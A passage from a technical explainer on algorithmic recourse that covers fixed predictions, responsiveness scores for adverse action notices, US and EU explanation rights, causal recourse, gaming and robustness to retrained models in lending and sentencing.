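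Because ReVer needs no data about individuals, outsiders can use it on any published linear score. Lawless and colleagues tested a Pennsylvania sentencing tool that uses 37 features to predict reoffending and classes anyone with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. They held age and gender fixed and let the whole criminal record change, subject to logical consistency. Nobody can erase a conviction, so this allows far more change than real life does, but it isolates the effect of age and gender. Using ReVer, they found two groups that could never be low-risk. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding as a prediction of reoffending for every male defendant under 21, whatever his record. In formal terms, {male, under 21} is a sufficient set for that prediction. Nobody had noticed this when experts and outside auditors examined the tool.

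### What 500 failures prove

Complete lists need features with a limited number of values, and ReVer needs a linear model. Cheon and colleagues avoid both requirements by sampling. Their method draws random permitted changes, adds any knock-on effects and runs the model on the results. They call the probability that such a change gets the desired decision the *responsiveness* of the prediction. (A version for single features helps to choose the reasons for a decision notice.)

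One success proves that recourse exists, provided the constraints are right. Failures are harder to interpret. If the true responsiveness is ρ, the chance that n independent draws all fail is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 500 failures and 95% confidence, the largest ρ one cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − ρ)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so ρ = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006.

One can therefore conclude that fewer than about 0.6% of the permitted changes would work, but one cannot rule out that some would. If the person has 10,000 equally likely options, as many as 59 could still succeed. More draws lower this limit, but never to zero.

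Random sampling can miss a change that a person could easily make. Suppose an approval requires one particular combination of ten yes-or-no features, all of which the person can change. A random combination has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the right one, so 500 draws miss it 61% of the time, even though the person may need to change only two of the ten features. Sampling is a quick way to find people who may have no recourse, but a lender should look for an exact proof before telling someone that nothing will help.

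Cheon and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested. They counted a prediction as fixed if they could show with 95% confidence that its responsiveness was below 1%. Even when prior arrests could be treated as cleared, 5,084 people had fixed predictions. The paper gives this as 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend, but 5,084 is 17.3% of all 29,400 people in the data, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher. With this many tests, some predictions will be wrongly counted as fixed unless the auditor corrects for the number of tests.

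They then relaxed one constraint at a time to find out which constraints were blocking people. Letting age at release or a history of drug abuse vary made the largest difference, which suggests that the model relied on these two features more than on the criminal record. Removing them from the model would largely solve the problem.

### Who decides what a person can change

All these proofs depend on the action set, which a person has to write. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) shows how much its limits matter for models that classify a new case from labelled examples without further training. One changeable feature is enough to give everyone recourse if features can rise or fall without limit, but when every feature is limited, one immutable feature may leave some people without recourse. Limits that are too loose therefore produce advice such as a tenfold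 rise in income, while limits that are too tight make recourse look impossible when it isn't.

A set of constraints written for everyone also leaves out individual circumstances. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) distinguish *hard* constraints, which are features a particular person can't change, from *soft* ones, which are features they would find difficult to change. They propose asking people about both before computing any advice. A person could mark the features they can't change and rank the others or rate how difficult each would be to change.

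One test of the effect used partly synthetic loan data in which four features could in principle change: income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. An exact solver searched for changes that would secure approval and produce a plausible profile, one at least as common in the data as the original.

| Features each person could change | People for whom the solver found recourse |
|---|---|
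| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

Budde and colleagues chose the changeable features at random, so the figures do not estimate how many real applicants lack recourse. They show how quickly options disappear as fewer features can be changed. A faster, approximate method found a change for 83.6% of people with only one changeable feature, but only about a quarter of the resulting profiles were plausible.

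Ranking features by how hard they are to change does not by itself prevent useless advice. Even when the solver used each person's ranking of the four features, it recommended that 39% to 49% of people change the one they had ranked hardest, depending on how heavily it penalised difficult changes. If that feature was impossible to change, the advice was useless. A form should therefore let people mark a feature as impossible to change, separately from ranking it.

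Ignoring individual constraints can also hide unfairness. In one simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so that it had no effect on income, savings or any other feature. They made race affect only which features people could change. An audit that assumed everyone could change all four features showed no racial gap, but one that used the individual constraints showed that some groups faced harder and less plausible changes.

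Budde and colleagues argue that people have no reason to answer dishonestly, since false answers only get them worse advice. This would change if the answers also determined who received financial help, for example from a government programme, because people could then gain by exaggerating their difficulties.

### Why a universal audit can show harm but not safety

Kothari and colleagues recommend auditing with constraints that apply to everyone, such as the rule that nobody gets younger. Each person faces these constraints and usually others of their own, so the inputs they can reach are a subset of those in the audit. If the model rejects every input in the audit, it also rejects every input the person can reach, and this proves that the person has no recourse.

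A person who has recourse under the universal constraints may still have none under their own. Suppose the audit finds that a refused applicant would get the loan by adding savings, but the applicant spends all their income on care for a parent. The approval is then outside their own reachable set, though the audit still counts them as having recourse. The 22.2% of predictions on *heloc* that the audit found to be fixed is therefore a minimum, because the other 77.8% were found to have recourse only under the universal constraints.

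The proof of harm holds only if every constraint applies to everyone. In their *german* audit, Kothari and colleagues treated the size and length of the loan as fixed, whereas Budde and colleagues treated both as changeable. Applicants can often ask for a smaller loan, so some people whose predictions the audit found to be fixed may have had recourse. When people disagree about a constraint, Kothari and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with only the constraints that everyone accepts, because any prediction that is still fixed will stay fixed however the disagreement is settled.

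## Choosing the reasons for a decision notice, and what the law requires

When a US lender refuses credit, it must give the applicant specific reasons, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. A model may use 40 features, so the lender needs a way to choose a few of them. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025), lenders typically score the features with SHAP or LIME and list the highest-scoring ones.

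Cheon and colleagues give the example of a person whose application was refused by a boosted-tree model. The four features with the largest SHAP scores were the person's history of late payments, credit use (the share of available credit already borrowed), age and number of dependants. The person could change only credit use, and no change in that alone would have led to an approval. Changing either monthly income or whether the person had multiple credit lines could have worked, but neither feature was on the list. They call such lists *reasons without recourse*.

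### Scoring a feature by how often changing it works

Their alternative is the *responsiveness score*, the share of permitted changes to one feature that get the desired class q:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(κ(x + a) = q | a ∈ Aⱼ(x)).

Here Aⱼ(x) contains every permitted change to feature j together with its knock-on effects, and each change is equally likely. A feature's score is the fraction of these changes that lead to approval, for example 3/4 for one feature and 1/4 for another. A notice usually names a feature without giving a target value, so someone who has to guess the value is more likely to succeed with the feature that scores 3/4.

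In another of their examples, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature is to find one, and the model would then approve the person, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the person can't change it.

The score depends on which changes the action set allows, so it is not the probability that a real person will succeed. Suppose a model approves anyone who earns over £50,000, and an applicant earns £40,000. If the action set allows any income up to £100,000, about half the possible changes lead to approval, so income scores 0.5. Raising the limit to £1 million increases the score to 0.95, although the applicant is no more likely to get a raise.

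Cheon and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on true responsiveness, since a person may face constraints that the lender doesn't know about. The bound is certain to hold only for scores of 0 and 1. For example, a score of 3/4 rises to 1 if an extra constraint rules out the one change in four that fails.

If every feature scores 0, either the prediction is fixed or the person has to change several features together to get a different one. The lender needs to use the methods for detecting fixed predictions to find out which is true.

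### What the lending study found

Cheon and colleagues tested the score on the *heloc*, *german* and *givemecredit* credit datasets. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each, and listed up to four reasons for every refusal. They also tried versions of SHAP and LIME restricted to features that people can change. The table gives the share of refused people for whom changing one feature could be enough, followed by the share whose list named at least one such feature:

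| Dataset | Model | One feature could be enough | LIME | SHAP | LIME, changeable only | SHAP, changeable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | logistic regression | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 29.7% |
| | boosted trees | 25.3% | 6.8% | 17.7% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| german | logistic regression | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| | boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% |
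| givemecredit | logistic regression | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 44.0% | 66.9% |
| | boosted trees | 76.0% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

For the logistic regression on *heloc*, 77.3% of SHAP lists and 92.7% of LIME lists included no feature that would help if changed alone. No method could have found such a feature for 59.0% of the people refused, because 22.2% had fixed predictions and 36.8% needed to change several features together. For the other 41.0%, SHAP lists included a useful feature in just over half of cases and LIME lists in about one in six.

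The results for *german* are worse for SHAP. Changing one feature could have been enough to reverse the decision for 74.2% of the people whom the logistic regression refused, but SHAP's explanations didn't include a useful feature for any of them. Restricting SHAP to the nine of 36 features that can change helped, but its explanations still lacked a useful feature for more than half of the people who could have benefited from one.

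The test is somewhat harsh, because a list gets no credit for naming two features that would work together. By definition, lists based on responsiveness scores contained only useful features. They averaged 2.3 features for the logistic regression on *heloc*, and the 59.0% of people whom no single feature could help got no list.

Results for one model may not carry over to another of the same type. In this study, 53.1% of the applicants refused by the boosted trees on *heloc* had no recourse, compared with 22.3% in Kothari and colleagues' study of the same data. A lender therefore has to test the model it uses.

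### Why the name of a feature is not enough

Cheon and colleagues also trained boosted trees on a version of *givemecredit* with exact amounts instead of bands, and examined all 23,459 refusals. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them if they had cut this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. If the notice said only "credit use", the applicant could cut it to 55% and be refused again, even though cutting it to 66% would have been enough.

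Another applicant earned 4,100 a month and could get the loan by changing their income, but only by reducing it by at least 581. Someone whose notice lists "monthly income" will naturally try to earn more.

Simple advice such as "earn at least this much" requires a feature for which every value past some threshold would reverse the refusal, and the change must be in the direction people expect. For 68% of the refused people, no feature met both conditions. SHAP identified a feature that met both for only about 6%.

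A notice can state the two ranges for credit use, but no lender should send a letter advising someone to earn less. Such advice would result from a problem with the model, which lenders can avoid by training a monotonic model, in which a higher income never counts against an applicant.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the regulation and an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must include either the specific reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to request them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones,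 and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence".

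A letter can therefore comply with the rules and still not tell the applicant which way to change the features it lists. A lender can't replace its list of principal reasons with the most responsive features, because a principal reason may be something the applicant cannot change. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people with fixed predictions and notifying developers or regulators instead. But Regulation B still entitles those people to reasons, so responsiveness scores can only supplement the required list.

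The commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons for a scoring system. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark and the other uses the average for all applicants. The choice can change the order of the reasons:

| | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
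|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Years in job | 12 | 20 | 22 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, the applicant is 5 points short on savings and 8 points short on years in the job, so years in the job is the first reason. But compared with everyone, the applicant is 20 points short on savings and 10 points short on years in the job, so savings is the first reason.

SHAP fits this rule well for simple models. If a model adds up points and the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points for it. SHAP then gives the same ranking as the method that uses all applicants. In a random forest or neural network, features have no separate points, so neither standard method can be applied. The commentary also accepts any other method with "substantially similar" results, but it is unclear how to test for similarity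 in these models.

The commentary to Regulation B recommends listing no more than four reasons, which will often be too few to guarantee a refusal. For boosted trees on the *german* data, subset-minimal sufficient explanations averaged nine features. Regulation B doesn't require the listed reasons to guarantee the refusal.

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars, which it has since withdrawn. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders could not use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the official sample forms when its reasons were inaccurate.

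The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in its notice *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gave low priority to enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) points out that, in the notice, the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents.

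Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03, with similar content, in May 2026. This may be a mistake for 2022-03, so a lender should find the circular before citing it. The basic duty doesn't depend on any circular. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and its commentary still requires accurate ones, whatever type of model the lender uses, although federal enforcement has weakened.

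States can add their own requirements. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), Colorado has adopted rules on automated decisions that cover both existing and new loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People have to request this information, whereas a US lender must send its notice unprompted.

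The EU's Court of Justice clarified the right in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, case C-203/22. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though CK's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK meaningful information about the logic of the check, and another court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

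The CJEU ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so providing an algorithm or formula is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not require that form.

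A company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. As MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports, the company has to inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests of both sides.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers cases where a human makes the final decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so the date may have changed, and the latest amended text will show which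 one applies.

### Correcting, contesting and improving a decision

A person who has been refused may want to correct an error, challenge the decision or get a better result next time. They need different information for each of these.

People need to see the values the lender used to be able to correct an error. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in data. Suppose the bank loses the form naming an applicant's guarantor and then advises the applicant to save more. The applicant can't tell from this advice that the form is missing.

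A sufficient explanation is more useful here because it limits what the person has to check. If "no savings" and "no guarantor" are both correct, the model would refuse the applicant whatever the rest of their data showed, so correcting a mistake about their job would not help. If either is wrong, the bank should correct it and run the model again.

Contesting a decision means asking the organisation to revoke or review it. Huang and Grote define *contestability* as providing information that a person can use as a basis for this demand. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. Contesting challenges a past decision and may put the person in conflict with the organisation, unlike recourse, which assumes that the current decision was acceptable and concerns a future one.

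The facts that best help a person challenge a decision are often ones they can't act on. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model rejects Kenji. It would have accepted him with another year of experience, which is the smallest change, but it would also have accepted him if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change, or only for changes Kenji can make, would not report that being white would have changed the result. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to use this fact to challenge the decision.

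Discrimination can also be detectable only when several features are changed together. A model might reject an applicant who is neither white nor a man, and still reject them if only one of these facts were different, but accept them if both were. Huang and Grote warn that the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of features that should not affect the decision.

For a model that a solver can handle, one sufficiency test can cover every combination of values for the protected features. If the person's other features are sufficient for the rejection, no change to the protected features alone would have reversed it. Passing the test doesn't rule out discrimination through a proxy, such as a postcode in a segregated city.

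Even a relevant counterfactual may not be enough. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was turned down for service jobs after scoring badly on personality tests. Besides showing that a better score would have got him an interview, he had to show that his illness caused the low score and was not relevant to how well he could do the job.

An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Kenji could then find out about the effect of race himself.

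For a better result next time, the most useful form is a conjunctive counterfactual explanation that involves only changes the person can make.

### What a useful notice contains

One letter can serve all three purposes if it has separate parts for them:

- the decision and the values the lender used, with instructions for correcting them
- the principal reasons, including those the person can't change, with the direction in which each counted
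- any change that would work, with a target value or range and the features that must stay the same
- how to request a human review and what evidence to send

The advice on changes depends on what the lender has established:

| Result of the search | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| One change is enough | "We would have approved your application if you had savings of at least £10,000 and the same job." |
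| Only several changes together work | "You would need both higher savings and a smaller loan. Neither is enough alone." |
| A proof that no permitted change works | "None of the changes we considered would lead our model to approve you." |
| No change found, but no proof | "We did not find a change that would lead to approval, but there may be one." |

For a fixed prediction, the letter should also list what the lender assumed the person cannot change. The lender may have treated the loan amount as fixed, for instance, when the applicant might be willing to borrow less. The letter should still give the principal reasons but make clear that they are not suggestions. The only remaining option may be a human review or a different product, and the lender should investigate why its model gives the applicant no way to change the prediction.

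### Advice can leave an unfair rule in place

It is useful for the refused loan applicant to know that finding a guarantor would get them approved, but this doesn't address whether a bank should favour people who have a relative or friend with money. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that recourse usually begins after someone else has fixed the target, such as credit or admission, and that it leaves out how the target came to be desirable and whether people can contest or revise it. Huang and Grote add that recourse makes it the person's job to change, which is misleading if the decision itself was wrong.

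The methods behind recourse can still produce evidence against a rule. Researchers have used them to find that a Pennsylvania sentencing tool could never class men under 21 as low-risk, and that a credit model would approve one applicant only if their income were lower. But such findings help only if someone with authority over the rule acts on them. Individual notices are also a poor way to judge a whole model, because that requires evidence of its accuracy and its effects on different groups. Huang and Grote consider this the responsibility of developers and the organisations that use the model.

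In US lending, one legal ground for challenging a criterion has recently narrowed. Under the "effects test", also known as disparate impact, a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB removed this test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. None of the three main changes that Cooley lists concerns decision notices. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other organisations are challenging the amendments in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

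## Whether the advice still holds once the person acts and the model is replaced

Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved them if they had £10,000 in savings and the same job. That statement applies only to the model the bank used that day. A year later the applicant has the money, but getting it may have changed other things about them, and the bank may have retrained its model. Either change can lead to a second refusal, even if the advice was correct when the bank gave it. The applicant may also get the loan and then be unable to repay it, because meeting the model's criteria doesn't necessarily make someone a safer borrower.

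### When changing one feature changes others

Some links between features are exact, and a lender can write them into the action set. Others are causal tendencies. For example, people who earn more usually save more.

A *structural causal model* describes such effects with one equation per feature, which gives the feature's value from its direct causes and some background factors. An *intervention* replaces one feature's equation with a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged, so it can affect the features that depend on the changed one but not the features that cause it. If income affects savings, a raise increases savings, but a gift of savings doesn't increase income.

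Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed searching for the cheapest intervention instead of the nearest counterfactual point. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, adapts their loan example. The bank approves an applicant if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000,

and savings depend on income:

savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit.

Take an applicant with an income of 75,000 and an initial deposit of 2,500, and so savings of 25,000. Their score is 200,000. The table shows three ways to reach the threshold (a little more than each secures the loan), with effort measured as the percentage by which the applicant has to change a feature themselves:

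| Change | Income | Savings | Score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income, with savings held fixed | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | 33% |
| Raise savings | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 | 20% |
| Raise income and let savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 | 13% |

The second row is the nearest counterfactual point, but the intervention in the third row takes the least effort, because each extra unit of income adds 1 point directly and another 1.5 through savings. A distance-based search misses this intervention because it counts the resulting 12% rise in savings as separate effort, for a total of 25%.

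Causal effects can also undermine a guarantee. Another applicant in this example has an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000, which lead to savings of 40,000 and a score of 250,000. The bank tells them that their income and deposit are enough for approval. They conclude that they don't need such large savings and spend 20,000. This lowers their score to 150,000, and the bank refuses the loan. Beckers proposes that an explanation should also list the features a person must not interfere with, in this case savings. Savings of 45,001 need no such warning, because they secure the loan at any income.

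### Being accepted and actually improving

In the same example, people with savings above 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box at the bank. Every applicant with a box gets a loan, so a model trained on past data might learn to approve anyone who has one. Renting a box could then get an applicant approved without making them any richer. Researchers call this *gaming* and distinguish it from *improvement*, which makes the good outcome itself more likely. A person can game a model in good faith by following the lender's advice.

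Correctly predicting how one feature affects another does not prevent gaming, because the calculation leaves out the outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, add the outcome to the causal model and look for changes that make a good outcome likely. In a simulated hiring case, the classifier could use both causes of skill, such as a university degree, and signs of skill from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their method advised people to get a degree or gain experience.

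In the simulations where gaming was possible and worthwhile, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse aimed at acceptance both produced improvement rates close to zero. When every feature was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could game the model, causal recourse aimed at acceptance also led to improvement. Improvement took more effort than gaming.

Gaming also tends to stop working once the model is retrained. Suppose 100 borrowers had a deposit box and 95 of them repaid. The bank then advises refused applicants to rent one, and 300 do and get loans, but only 120 of them repay. The repayment rate among box holders is now 215 out of 400, or 54%, so a retrained model will no longer count a box in an applicant's favor, and someone who rented one on last year's advice is refused again.

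*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines the property that rules this out. Advice is *performatively valid* if everyone who follows it and is accepted by the original model is also accepted by the best possible updated model, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. In the earlier simulations, improvement-focused advice reliably led to acceptance by the refitted model.

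A lender could also look for a model that its own advice doesn't make obsolete. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, call a model *stable* if retraining it on the people who followed its advice gives the same model. They assume that the score is linear, the causal graph is known, effort grows with the square of the change, and everybody follows the advice. They prove that, under some further technical conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if people respond weakly enough.

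The proof covers hardly any real behaviour. On both loan datasets, it applied only when the strength of people's response was below about 0.00000001. In practice, retraining converged far more often than the proof guaranteed. On partly synthetic data with seven features, it converged for weak responses but not at strengths of 5, 10 or 15. On data from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, it converged within a few rounds at every strength tested. The stable models did better on the changed population than a model trained as if nobody would respond, and their advantage grew with the strength of the response.

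### How offering recourse can raise the error rate

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, found that recourse can make decisions less accurate even when people truly improve. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and approves anyone with at least 50%. It refuses someone with a 10% chance, and this is a mistake only one time in ten. The cheapest successful change takes the applicant just to the boundary, where the bank approves them. There are two extreme cases:

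- In the *compliant* case, their chance of repaying really rises to 50%. The approval is then a mistake half the time.
- In the *defiant* case, their chance stays at 10%. The approval is then a mistake nine times in ten.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that, in both the compliant and defiant cases, the error rate of the most accurate possible classifier rises if any refused people act on such advice. In an example with two overlapping bell-shaped groups, where everyone refused follows the advice, the error rate rises from 12% (which the paper rounds to 0.1) to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case.

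They also tested the compliant case on real data. They estimated the outcomes with a separately trained model, because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had made the changes. For census data about income, they computed the changes with Wachter and colleagues' method. The error rate rose from 21% to 30% for a logistic regression and from 16% to between 27% and 38% for five neural networks, but fell from 15% to 5% for boosted trees.

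Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. Their case is strong when applicants game the classifier but weaker when they really improve, because the error rate doesn't measure the rise in the applicant's chance of repaying from 10% to 50%. The extra errors occur because the advice takes the applicant only as far as the decision boundary. If it had taken them to a true 95% chance of repaying, the bank would have made fewer mistakes about them than before. The result is therefore mainly an argument against advising the smallest change that flips the decision, which is what most methods compute.

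A lender can also anticipate the effect of recourse and make its rule stricter. If everyone within a certain distance of the boundary will follow the advice, the lender can move the boundary by that distance. The same people then get loans as without recourse, but some whom the lender would have approved at once have to make changes first. In the defiant case, these changes don't make them safer borrowers and the error rate stays the same, while in the compliant case they do become safer borrowers and the lender makes fewer errors.

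### When nobody is sure what causes what

Causal advice depends on a causal model, but the true model is generally unknown, as Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. They allowed for uncertainty in the model's equations but assumed that the graph, which shows which features affect which, was known.

Data alone often can't determine the causal graph. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant. The data show that savings and debt are related, but not whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph leads to a refusal under the other. An action that sets both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because it no longer matters whether savings affect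 debt or debt affects savings.

Li and colleagues start from all the graphs that fit the data's pattern of dependences equally well. For each graph, they estimate the equations and their uncertainty. One of their two methods looks for the cheapest action that works under every graph. This may not exist, so the other method accepts an action that works under a chosen share of the graphs. They tested both on simulated people, for whom they knew the true graph:

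| Features | Advice must work under | People offered advice, of 1,000 | Advice that really worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | every graph | 906 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80% of graphs | 925 | 95.4% |
| 10 | every graph | 548 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 80% of graphs | 688 | 51.6% |
| 20 | every graph | 341 | 76.8% |
| 20 | 80% of graphs | 436 | 43.4% |

The percentages are averages over ten runs. With 20 features, 95 more people received advice under the looser requirement, but the number helped fell from 251 to 184. All 436 recommendations made under this requirement passed a fresh check against the estimated models. They often failed in reality because the requirement allowed an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four.

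Requiring advice to work under every possible graph adds little effort when people have enough options. In a partly synthetic loan problem with eight possible graphs, advice that worked under all of them took about 6% more effort than advice that worked under half (7.06 units against 6.63). But when applicants could not change their savings directly, the stricter requirement could be met for only 19 people in 1,000, compared with 202 for the looser one.

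Neither method offers protection if the true graph is missing from the list. Li and colleagues assume that someone supplies a correct description of the possible graphs and that no unmeasured factor affects several features at once. A bank can't easily check either assumption.

### Preparing for a slightly different model

Retraining can invalidate advice even if nobody games the model and the causal graph is certain. *Robust recourse* requires a change to work for a whole set of models M:

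minimise cost(x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t for every model f in M,

where t is the score needed for approval. It is enough to check the model in M that gives x′ the lowest score.

ROAR, a method from 2021, takes M to be all models whose weights differ from the current ones by at most a set amount. This is simple, but it treats every weight as equally uncertain, even though the data may determine one precisely and barely constrain another.

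Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, instead try to cover all models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one. This collection is known as the *Rashomon set*. They approximate it by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is long in the directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. For a linear model with best weights θ, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x′ is

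θᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′).

Here ε is the permitted loss of fit, and the matrix H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from θ.

For example, suppose income and savings each have a weight of 1, an applicant starts at 0 on both, and approval requires a score of 1. Let ε be 0.01, and let H be diagonal, with entries 0.2 for income and 0.02 for savings. The weight on income could then be as low as 0.68 and the weight on savings as low as 0. Under the current model, raising either feature by 1 is enough. To be approved under every model in the ellipsoid, an applicant who changes only income has to raise it by 1.46. No increase in savings alone is enough, because one of the models gives savings a weight of 0.

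The example also shows the weakness of a simpler remedy, aiming for a higher score than necessary. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) lets the user ask for the smallest change that gives, say, 80% confidence in approval instead of just over 50%. This is easy to understand and helps when people carry out a change imperfectly. But an applicant who raised savings by 2 would have twice the score they needed, and an equally good model could still refuse them.

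Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger ε always requires a larger change. They measured the extra effort on small neural networks, where they let only the last layer vary. One test retrained the networks with different random starting points, and a harsher one deliberately disturbed their weights while keeping the fit within 10% of the original. The table shows how often advice worked for every model in the test, and the average size of the change in standardised units:

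| Dataset and test | Method | Worked for every model | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, retrained | ROAR | 86% | 1.86 |
| | ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 |
| Diabetes, disturbed weights | ROAR | 31% | 1.86 |
| | ElliCE | 98% | 3.22 |
| FICO credit, disturbed weights | T:Rex | 0% | 2.77 |
| | ElliCE | 100% | 5.06 |

T:Rex is a method with probabilistic guarantees. Protecting against ordinary retraining took 16% more effort than ROAR's advice, and protecting against the harsher test took 73% more. On the credit data, the robust change was 83% larger than one that always failed.

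The guarantee covers only models inside the ellipsoid, which approximates the set of models that fit today's data well. A bank that retrains after a recession uses different data, and its best new model may lie far outside the ellipsoid.

### One change for models of different kinds

A lender might replace a linear model with boosted trees, which no small change to the linear model's weights could produce. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, therefore starts from an explicit list of similarly accurate models of any kind. "Predictive multiplicity" means that such models give different predictions for some individuals. The algorithm, ORPM, finds the best change within an effort limit for a weighted combination of the models, then gives more weight to the models that scored this change badly, and repeats.

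For linear models, Jabbari proves that the average of these changes comes close to the best achievable worst-case score. For neural networks, the proof requires a limit on the error in each round, which the search used in the experiments doesn't guarantee. Even a perfect result may not work for every model, because there may be no permitted change that does.

Jabbari measured how much harder it is to satisfy many models at once, using 24 linear models of the German credit data. The effort limit was 2, enough to move one feature by two standard deviations:

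| What has to be possible within the limit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Satisfy one model (average over the 24) | 92.5% |
| Satisfy each model, with a different change for each | 64.4% |
| Satisfy all 24 models with one change | 57.2% |

ORPM's success rate was 57.1%, so almost all the failures were unavoidable at that limit. Raising the limit to 5 increased the rate to 99.7%. People who can make a larger change can therefore get nearly complete protection, while the others lose the option they had under a single model.

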